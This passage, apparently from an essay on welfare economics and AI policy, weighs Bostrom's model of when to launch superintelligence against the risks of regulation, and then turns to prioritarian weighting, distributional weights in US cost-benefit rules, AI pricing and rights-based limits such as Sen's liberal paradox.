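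Assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is 62 million (170,000 a day), or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are decades from death, and the rate will rise slowly as they age. If it is 0.9% when the time comes to launch, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is then nearly ten years rather than eight months. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay increases less, from 2.6 years to about four. The 97% limit stays the same because it depends on how many years people have left, not on when they die.

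### Discounting and very long lives

The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year today. Bostrom tests a pure time preference of 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years of life today, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33, so the limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%. However, pure time preference is hard to reconcile with welfarism.

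A better argument for caution is that extra years may add less value the longer a life already is. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, for example, 1,400 years would be worth only about six times as much as 40, and the highest risk of death worth accepting for the longer life would be 83%.

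*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds these assumptions to the timing model one by one. The next table gives the best delay for an initial risk of 50%. The last column includes the discount, the better quality of life and the diminishing value of extra years.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | No discount | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good | Also with diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
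| None | None | Never launch | None | None |
| 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

The choice of values hardly affects the best launch date when safety research is fast, but a modest change in values can move that date by decades when research is slow. Nobody has measured how fast the launch risk falls, or even shown that it falls at a steady rate.

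A short delay can still mean accepting a large risk. On the assumptions in the last column, if the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%. If it falls by 50% a year, the risk at the best launch time is about 4%.

### Why a late pause may work better

The timing model assumes that a year of safety research achieves the same percentage reduction in risk whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks this research will progress fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work.

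In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50%.

If society could also choose when to reach AGI, and the initial risk were 50%, it would do best to skip the ten years of slow progress, build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

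The lengths of these pauses come largely from the schedule Bostrom assumes, in which progress slows down at exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years. If research did not speed up after AGI arrived, there would be less reason to hurry towards it. The model also assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only once it is launched, so researchers can study a finished system safely before then. And developers may be unable to pause at that stage, since Bostrom estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead of its rivals, and a rival that keeps going could overtake it.

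He also considers safety tests that show how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, instead of a fixed date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results justify launching sooner. The tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

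Progress in ordinary medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. If other treatments had already brought death rates down to the level he expects from superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting. In one of his scenarios, with a 50% initial risk and AGI already available, the best pause would then be 6.3 years instead of 1.3.

### The limits of Bostrom's argument

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. He sets aside everyone who might live in later centuries, although extinction would prevent all their lives. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. (On the same view, he finds that extra weight for the worse off favours an even earlier launch.)

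The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it strange that Bostrom focuses on living people, since his earlier work helped to found longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. He thinks readers will come away with a case for rushing, while Bostrom can answer critics by saying that he only explored one moral view. Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject the whole idea rather than name a figure such as 20%. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

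Readers raised similar objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his overall view but may be part of a more plausible one, so its implications are worth knowing. He conceded that people may well quote the paper misleadingly. On preferences, he said that concern for children favours delay, while concern for elderly parents favours speed. A preference for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he has not done.

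One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Even if he is right about governments, a welfarist has no reason to copy them. His calculation gives good reason to think that delay greatly harms people alive today. It cannot show that an early launch is best overall, because a welfarist who also counts future people would accept far less risk.

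Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military. Better chips and algorithms may accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Officials may turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. He worries less about a leading developer that pauses to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up, while a government moratorium has no such natural end.

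### How governments err

Economists have studied several reasons government action goes wrong. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they benefit the industry instead. Suppose a licensing rule keeps new AI companies out of a market. Ten million customers each pay $6 more a year, and three established firms each gain $15 million. Customers lose $60 million in total and the firms gain $45 million, but no customer will spend a day fighting a rule that costs her $6, while each firm could profitably spend millions defending it.

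In a Cato Institute podcast in July 2026, the economist John Cochrane argued that AI companies have an especially strong reason to want such rules. They have spent huge sums on models that may lose their lead within months, so they would benefit from anything that kept rivals out. Their support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would help the public, but it is also weak evidence of capture, because a company that sincerely feared a dangerous race would ask for rules too.

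Officials also usually know less about a product than the company that makes it, and they get uneven feedback about their mistakes. If a regulator approves a dangerous medicine, the people it harms can be identified and can sue, but patients who die while the regulator delays a good one may never learn that a treatment was ready. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to refuse approval too often.

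Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. New York City limited taxi licences in 1937, when the Depression had filled the streets with drivers. After the war the number settled at 11,787 and stayed there until 1996. Because scarcity made their licences valuable, owners had a strong reason to oppose new ones, even if passengers needed more taxis. An AI rule based on how much computing power a developer uses could also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computing power.

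### Evidence from nuclear power

Cochrane says vague fears shut off nuclear power for a generation and left the world with dirtier and more expensive electricity. He gives no figures, but economists have measured some of these effects.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The closures had a net social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by the additional fossil fuel pollution. Policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of nuclear accidents to think the closures were worth it.

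This is strong evidence of an error that a proper welfare test would have caught, but the error was closing working reactors, and Cochrane mainly objects to rules that stopped companies from building them. The evidence on construction is more mixed. Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of US plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. The cost of a containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Workers at recent sites were also up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

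### Evidence from medicines

Drug approval is a closer parallel to licensing AI, because a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the benefit of getting drugs to patients sooner was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The paper's extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life, which attributes to the reform all the damage from drugs that companies submitted in those years and that later left the market for safety reasons.

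The study supports the claim that slow approval leads to deaths, although its figure for years gained was converted from a sum of money and so depends on the value the researchers put on a year of life. It gives less support to deregulation, because Congress reduced the delay by giving the regulator more staff, and companies still had to prove that their drugs worked.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated how much proof the agency should require by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes. In a standard trial, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. They found that this chance should be 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard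 was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer, and an agency that applies one standard to every disease will make both errors.

Delay also produced one of the same agency's greatest successes. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries where doctors prescribed it widely, and her delay largely spared Americans from the same harm.

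### A regulation that worked

A US air pollution programme is an example of a successful intervention with a measured benefit. From 2003, it capped summer emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone smog, in eastern and midwestern states. Power plants and factories could trade emission permits, so those that could cut pollution cheaply made more of the cuts.

Deschênes, Greenstone and Shapiro (2017), in *Defensive Investments and the Demand for Air Quality*, found that the programme reduced ozone, deaths and spending on medicines. They valued the fall in deaths at about $1.3 billion a year and the saving on medicines at about $800 million. They compared summers with winters, states inside the programme with states outside it, and years before it began with years after, so a trend that affected every state or every season equally could not explain the results.

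This programme had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Instruments could measure each chimney's emissions, doctors already knew a good deal about what ozone does to lungs, and companies could buy equipment that reduced emissions. The programme also limited companies' total emissions but let them find the cheapest way to comply, and officials did not have to decide which power stations were safe enough to open.

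### The petition of July 2026

In July 2026, economists publicly debated this issue in the case of AI. More than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a petition called "We Must Act Now" (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

According to The National, the petition consists of three statements. The first is that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses among the risks and higher living standards among the benefits. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand these effects and to build "incentives, guardrails, and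 institutions" that steer AI towards helping people, as quoted in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Korinek compared the situation to driving in fog, but Cochrane drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In a post that Axios quoted, he mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". According to The National, he was relieved that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine and doubted that governments struggling with basic education and public works could manage AI. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, joked that he favoured "guardrails for the people who build guardrails for awesome new technologies".

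Cochrane argued on the Cato Institute podcast that anyone who wants a regulation should identify a market failure, show how the rule would fix it and consider how the rule itself could fail. He thought the petition did none of this. On jobs, he pointed out that earlier technologies had destroyed some kinds of work and created more, and that US unemployment was only 4.1%. He thought governments could respond to job losses if they appeared. He worried most about requiring approval before a model's release, because chatbots are a means of communication and he expected officials to use the power to censor them.

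The petition's lack of detail also troubled people less hostile to government. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) wanted to know exactly which actions the petition called for. He warned against the fallacy that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done. His objection is hard to answer from the petition alone, because nobody can compare the expected welfare of an unnamed policy with that of doing nothing.

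### Comparing failures case by case

Interventionists rightly reply that a list of bad regulations shows that officials make mistakes, just as a list of industrial disasters shows that companies do. Neither list shows whether officials or companies would do worse with a particular technology. The economist Harold Demsetz warned in 1969 against the "nirvana" approach, which compares a real market with an ideal government, and the same objection applies to comparing a real government with an ideal market.

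Both sides cite history selectively. According to The National, supporters of intervention cite the Great Depression, climate change and social media as cases in which the American state left private actors largely alone and serious harm followed. Sceptics cite spam filters and antivirus software, which companies developed to make the internet safer, and car manufacturers' invention of seat belts and airbags. But the history of seat belts also supports intervention. US rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use rose sharply after states began requiring people to wear them.

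Cochrane's demand for a market failure is also easier to meet for some AI risks than for others. When a cheaper competitor takes a worker's job, she suffers a loss, but customers gain from the lower price, so her loss does not by itself show that the market has failed. A welfarist may still want to help her, perhaps with money or training, without steering the technology. An accident that kills people who had no dealings with the developer is a standard externality, which is the kind of market failure Cochrane asks for.

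A government can respond after it sees unemployment rising, although some of the harm will already have happened, but it may not get the chance to respond after a catastrophe. Cochrane notes that aeroplanes were dangerous at first and that people solved the problems as they arose. They could do so because each crash killed a limited number of people and others could investigate the cause.

The risk of delay and error also depends on the form of intervention. Cochrane accepts that governments did well to promise to buy Covid vaccines in advance and to fund some basic research. Neither policy required officials to approve each product or gave established firms a way to keep rivals out. Where a risk does require approval, a government can reduce errors in advance. Fees from developers can pay for enough reviewers to avoid long queues, and an expiry date can force legislators to reconsider a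 rule once its original reason has gone. In a close case, like the earlier licensing example, these measures can determine whether licensing is worthwhile.

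## The case for extra weight on the worse off

The cases for intervention and for restraint mostly add up gains and losses regardless of how well off the affected people are. Prioritarians reject this unweighted sum. The best-known statement of their view is Derek Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997).

### The release decision with priority

The prioritarian function W adds up g(w) for each person, where w is the person's welfare and g rises more slowly as w increases. The square root is a simple choice for g. The table uses it to evaluate the AI release that would raise ninety people's welfare from 36 to 38 and lower ten people's from 16 to 6.

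| Group | √welfare each if blocked | √welfare each if released | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people | 6.00 | 6.16 | +14.8 |
| 10 people | 4.00 | 2.45 | −15.5 |
| Sum for all 100 | 580.0 | 579.3 | −0.7 |

The weighted total falls, so this prioritarian blocks a release that a utilitarian would allow. The ninety gain 1.8 times as much welfare as the ten lose, but each unit the ten lose counts about 1.89 times as much as each unit the ninety gain.

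If g raises welfare to a power between 0 and 1, the release passes when the power is above about 0.54 and fails when it is lower. It therefore fails only narrowly under the square root, which is a power of 0.5. No experiment can show which power is right, but a prioritarian can look at what each one implies in simple cases. Under the square root, for example, a small gain to someone at welfare level 9 counts as much as a gain twice as large to someone at level 36. Anyone who finds this excessive has reason to pick a higher power, and may end up allowing the release.

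Maximin also rules out the release, but it would rule it out even if the ten lost only a hundredth of a unit each and everyone else's welfare doubled. Prioritarians would allow the release in that case, which is the main reason many people who care about the worst off prefer prioritarianism to maximin.

### Why welfare should count for more at the bottom

Parfit separated priority from equality. An egalitarian thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, and so must see something good in making the better off worse off, even if nobody gains. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. The objection does not apply to prioritarians, because W falls whenever anyone's welfare falls and nobody else's rises. He compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe because the air is thin and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.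 On the prioritarian view, a state has no reason to ban an AI tutor merely because only some families can afford it, unless its sale harms the others.

Adler argues in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) that each person has a claim in favour of the outcome that is better for her, and that the claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is. This supports the Pigou-Dalton principle, according to which an outcome improves if one unit of welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions or affecting anyone else. A utilitarian ranks the two outcomes equally, since total welfare is the same. The principle leads to the prioritarian function when combined with the requirement that unaffected people should not influence the ranking, and with a few milder conditions.

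Utilitarians reply that a unit of welfare already measures how much good something does for a person, so it is odd to give the same amount of good more weight when it goes to someone worse off. They suspect that people who favor this extra weight are really thinking of money, since the same sum does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

### Weighting money and weighting welfare

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses the example of a $100 bill to distinguish prioritarianism from utilitarianism. A poor person will usually benefit more from the money than a rich person, which is one reason to give it to her. But suppose the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so both would benefit equally. A utilitarian is then indifferent, while a prioritarian still prefers to give it to the poor person because she is worse off overall.

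The two kinds of weight multiply. If an extra dollar adds twice as much welfare for someone at welfare level 9 as for someone at level 36, a utilitarian gives the worse-off person's dollar twice the weight. A prioritarian who values the square root of welfare doubles that again, giving it four times the weight.

The US government briefly offered its agencies weights of the utilitarian kind. Circular A-4 is the guide that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues for cost-benefit analysis of regulations. The revision of November 2023 let agencies weight each income group's net benefits by

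weight = (group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

OMB estimates the curvature at 1.4. Suppose the national median income is $80,000, and a rule gives $50 million of benefits to a group with incomes of $40,000 while imposing $100 million of costs on a group with incomes of $160,000. Without weights, the rule has a net cost of $50 million. With weights of 2.64 for the poorer group and 0.38 for the richer group, the benefits are worth $132 million and the costs $38 million, so the rule passes with a net benefit of $94 million.

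*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes these weights as a new option based on the marginal utility of income, meaning the welfare that one more dollar brings. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends such weights because they make a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. A utilitarian can fully accept this reason, but a prioritarian would want to add further weight for the worse off.

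Weights of either kind can mislead when losses are large, because they depend on where people start. In the release example, the slope of the square root is 1/12 at a welfare of 36 and 1/8 at 16. An official who used these slopes as fixed weights would count a gain of 15 for the ninety and a loss of 12.5 for the ten, and would approve the release. An official who did the full calculation would reject it, because each unit the ten lose matters more as they fall from 16 to 6. Adler's warning that weights only approximate a social welfare function is therefore especially relevant to a technology that could take away people's livelihoods.

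Kip Viscusi, an economist who reviewed the draft circular for OMB, urged the office to abandon the weights. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's social welfare function* warns that the weights could waste substantial resources when agencies apply them to property losses, and could protect people unequally against death. The second problem arises because richer people will pay more for safety. If their willingness to pay rises with income as fast as the weights fall, every life counts equally. If it rises only in proportion to income, the life of someone on twice the median income counts 0.76 times as much as that of someone on the median. Since a rich person who dies young also loses nearly everything, any welfarist should find this troubling.

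The weights were not in force long enough for anyone to see how they would work in practice. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so on 12 February. In April it also revoked the 2023 edition of a companion guide that contained the same weights (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). As of late June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no new version of Circular A-4. The 2003 version calls for agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but provides no weights for adding up the results.

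### Pricing AI that replaces workers

In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how much distribution affects the price of AI. They imagine a company with a monopoly over an AI that can do a job at half the cost of a worker, and repeat the calculation for 525 US occupations.

A company that cares only about profit sets its price P by Lerner's rule,

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

where MC is the cost of one more unit and ε measures how sharply demand falls as the price rises. A socially minded company replaces the 1 with a number M. Concern for total welfare lowers M, because cheaper AI reaches more people. Concern for poor households raises M if the AI competes with them for work, and lowers it if the AI competes with the rich. A wish to avoid disrupting the labour market always raises M. With ε at 3, a profit-seeking company charges 50% above cost in the long run. If it values a dollar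 of benefit to households at 50 cents of profit, M is 0.5 and the markup is 20%.

Markups start lower than this because workers still compete with the AI. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4% of the affected labour moves to other work each year.

| What the company or planner values | Markup at launch, low-paid jobs | Markup at launch, high-paid jobs | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 32% | 32% | 50% |
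| Profit and total welfare | About 15% | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit and welfare, with more weight on poorer households | 0.1 points higher | 14% | About 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Well above 32% | Above 32% | 50% |
| All of these | 33% | 15% | 20% |
| Planner: welfare and stable wages, without a profit motive | 7% | Under 1% | 0% |

Extra weight on poorer households hardly changes the price, partly because low-paid workers often live in households that are not poor. Cashiers' households, for example, are at the 42nd percentile of income on average. Many of the poorest households have no earnings that AI could reduce. The benefit of a lower price also grows with the amount of AI in use, while the harm to wages does not grow in the same way. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded monopolist should mostly refrain from using its market power, and that a tax on AI could hurt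 consumers substantially while protecting workers only a little.

They also test multiplying each weight's difference from the average by ten, which adds only about one percentage point to the markup for low-paid jobs. This test is less demanding than it sounds because the original weights, inferred from the US tax system, are mild. Under those weights, the company would give up $1 of profit to add $1.90 to incomes at the bottom or $3 at the top. The multiplication raises the weight on the poorest households to only about 1.5 times the average, while gains to the richest start to count as losses. By comparison, the 2023 circular would have given a weight of 2.64 to a group on half the median income. The weights also stay fixed, so a cashier's weight does not rise if their earnings collapse.

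The model is therefore better evidence about mild priority than about strong priority. It also leaves out catastrophic risk, and distribution matters more in it when several companies compete, since competition has already brought prices close to cost. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

### Whether priority favours an earlier superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick may also die before the odds improve. Poor countries have younger populations, which might seem to give their people more reason to wait, but Bostrom replies that this narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy with rich countries and does not close it.

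Bostrom's conclusion depends on how lifespan affects who counts as badly off. If being badly off means having few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If it means having lived few years so far, the young get extra weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this second measure. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the younger one has no stronger claim to it. He prefers to count total lifespan, which in rich countries favours a somewhat earlier launch because the young can expect to gain from decades of medical progress anyway. In poor countries the effect is unclear, since many children there die in infancy.

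Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view would make the best launch date significantly later, because the young could lose most of a normal life while the old have already had theirs. He answers that people think little of extra years in old age because those years now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that their claims are as strong as those of a child who might die at ten.

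The argument also holds only if the worse off receive the benefits, and Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would get them. He calculates a 33% limit on acceptable risk for a launch that raises remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, assuming that everyone gets the treatments. For someone with only a one-in-four chance of getting them, life expectancy after a successful launch is 45 years and the limit falls to 11%. Access matters less if the treatments add centuries. If they raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years for those who get them, the same person's limit is still about 89%. But a treatment that arrives twenty years late cannot help someone with ten years left. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, and a decade later most people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them still could not get them. Priority for the global poor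 therefore supports a faster launch only if there is a credible plan to share the benefits.

### Whether taxes should do the redistributing

Many economists accept that the poor deserve more help but think governments should provide it through taxes and benefits, and judge technology by its total gains. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). A rule that shifts money from rich to poor discourages work much as an equally redistributive tax would, because both reduce the reward for earning more. The rule also distorts the activity it governs. A government could therefore choose the efficient rule, redistribute through the tax, and leave everybody better off.

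This is a good reason to release the AI system with compensation rather than block it, since the ninety could afford to compensate the ten. But if the legislature will not arrange the payment, a regulator has to choose between release without compensation and no release, and the prioritarian calculation favours no release. Money also cannot compensate people killed in an accident, and no government taxes the whole world to compensate those who lose in other countries.

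Lehr and Restrepo point out that in earlier models, where governments have few other tools, a small tax on any technology that worsens inequality always raises welfare. In an efficient market, the first units of technology that the tax removes were worth barely more than they cost, so losing them does little harm, while even a small tax helps displaced workers. Under a monopoly, the company already restricts supply, so even a small tax removes units worth much more than they cost. Lehr and Restrepo also find that more progressive taxes weaken the distributional reason for changing the price of AI, and that full redistribution removes it. How much extra weight technology policy should give the worse off therefore depends on what the tax system already does for people who lose out from the technology.

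### Priority under risk

Prioritarians can get strange results under risk, whether they apply g to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out. Suppose a new technology would give each of two people an even chance of a well-being level of 25 or 1, and without it both would be at 10 for certain. Each person's expected well-being with the technology is 13, so both want it.

Suppose a technology gives each of two people an equal chance of ending up with welfare of 25 or 1, and each would have 10 without it. Both people want the technology, which raises the expected welfare of each from 10 to 13. A planner who gives extra weight to the worse off by taking the square root of each outcome values each person's gamble at (5 + 1)/2 = 3. This is less than √10, or about 3.16, the value of going without the technology, so the planner refuses it.

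If the planner applies the square root to expected welfare, the technology is worth √13, or 3.61, to each person, and the planner accepts it. But if one person's win always comes at the other's expense, one person is certain to end up at 25 and the other at 1, for a weighted total of 6. The planner has then chosen a policy that is sure to produce an outcome the planner ranks below the safe one, whose weighted total is 6.32. A utilitarian has neither problem, since expected total welfare is 26 with the technology and 20 without it.

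Adler applies the priority weighting g to people's welfare in each outcome rather than to their expected welfare. Expected welfare describes what people can foresee, and someone who ends up at welfare level 1 is badly off however good her chances once looked. Applying g to outcomes seems the better choice for a catastrophe, although a prioritarian who does so must sometimes overrule what everyone would choose for themselves.

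Giving extra weight to the worse off also weakens Bostrom's conclusion. He gives that weight to people who would be badly off without superintelligence, but a failed launch would itself make people badly off, and the youngest most of all. Consider a ten-year-old who would otherwise live to 75 but would gain another 1,400 years from a successful launch. If all years count equally, she should accept a risk of death of up to 95%. If the planner values each possible life by the square root of its total length, the limit falls to 84%. For an eighty-year-old with ten years left, it falls only from 99% to 98%. Priority for people who would die young therefore favours a later launch, contrary to the priority for the old and ill that Bostrom emphasises.

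## The case for rights as limits on aggregate welfare

A prioritarian who blocks the AI release still decides by adding up weighted gains and losses. Slightly milder weights would make the total favour the release, and the ten people would lose their livelihoods. Believers in rights object to letting a person's fate depend on such a sum. They hold that governments and companies may not do certain things to a person, even when doing so would produce more welfare.

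### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls traced the trouble with aggregation to a bad analogy between a society and a person. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation this year to be healthy for the next ten, because the same person has both the pain and the health. Utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, but in a society the person who bears the loss gets none of the gains. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

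In the release example the total rises by 80, but nobody's life improves by 80. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's version of this point: if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody there feels twice the pain. Critics also raise the objection against cost-benefit analysis. *So severe and close restraint*, an article on public health emergencies, reports that these critics think a policy must be justifiable to everyone it affects, which a favourable total does not ensure.

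Utilitarians reply that they know people are separate, which is why they count each person's welfare equally. The ninety who would gain from the release are separate people too, and blocking it leaves each of them worse off than they would have been with it.

Robert Nozick drew the stronger conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, limits on action that hold even when violating them would produce more welfare. A government that accepted both side constraints and the welfarist test would choose the policy with the highest expected welfare among those that violate nobody's rights.

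Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what officials themselves may do even when violating a right would prevent more violations by others. Suppose officials could frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five people. Someone who wanted as few violations as possible would frame him, because one wrongful killing is fewer than five, but Nozick's constraint forbids it.

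Nozick also imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more welfare out of resources than anyone else does. Some philosophers think digital minds could one day fit this description. Suppose 110 units of food must be divided between a monster, which gets 10 units of welfare from each, and a woman, who gets 1. A utilitarian gives the monster everything. A prioritarian who maximizes the sum of the square roots of their welfare gives the monster 100 units and the woman 10, which leaves the monster with 100 times her welfare. Giving priority to the worse off therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Nozick's answer is that if the food is hers, nobody may take it from her, however much the monster would gain.

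Not every loss violates a right, however. Nozick's rights protect people against force, theft and fraud, and nobody has a right to keep her customers. He would therefore allow the release in which ten people lose their livelihoods, although the square-root prioritarian would block it.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Even a very small amount of liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) illustrates this with a prude, a lewd man and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy making the prude read it even more.

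| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | Best | Worst |
| The prude reads it | Middle | Best |
| The lewd man reads it | Worst | Middle |

Now suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads the book.

1. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude decides. Nobody reading it is therefore better than the prude reading it.
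2. If the choice is between the lewd man reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd man decides. His reading it is therefore better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men prefer the prude to read it rather than the lewd man. By the Pareto principle, the prude reading it is better than the lewd man reading it.

These steps form a circle. Whichever outcome society picks, another one is better.

The proof does not depend on the book. Suppose person 1 may decide between outcomes x and y, and person 2 between z and w, with all four different. Let person 1 rank them w, x, y, z from best to worst, and person 2 rank them y, z, w, x. Person 1's right makes x better than y, and person 2's makes z better than w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x, so the Pareto principle puts y above z and w above x. Together this gives

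x > y > z > w > x

which no ranking can satisfy. In the book example the two pairs share an outcome. If both people had a right over the same pair, they would contradict each other as soon as they disagreed. A method of choice that must handle every possible set of preferences therefore cannot give even two people one protected decision each and always respect unanimous preferences.

The theorem also holds for weaker rights. A set of university slides, also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), states it for rights that work in only one direction, so the prude may refuse to read the book but has no right to insist on reading it. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the result to people who understand and describe the same events differently.

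A similar problem arises when a government adds up preferences about other people's private lives. Suppose a lonely man gains 50 units of welfare from an AI companion, and each of 1,000 neighbours loses 0.1 because he dislikes the idea. The neighbours lose 100 in total, so a welfarist who counts every preference would support a ban. Most liberals would say the neighbours' disapproval should not count.

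Philosophers have proposed several ways to escape the paradox. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people may waive their rights. If each man exercises his own, the lewd man reads the book, but both would prefer the prude to read it. They could therefore agree that only the prude will read it. Sen objected that somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading. Nozick left rights out of the social ranking. Each man first decides whether to read the book himself, and society then ranks only the options that remain.

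A welfarist can also deny that the preferences in step 3 are about welfare. On an experience account of welfare, the lewd man loses nothing if he never learns what the prude reads. This removes the conflict in the book example, but the welfarist can then no longer rely on preferences, which were the economists' main way of measuring welfare.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Sen's result concerns liberty, but Kaplow and Shavell published a broader one in 2001 and defended it in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004). They argue that anyone who gives weight to something besides welfare must sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody.

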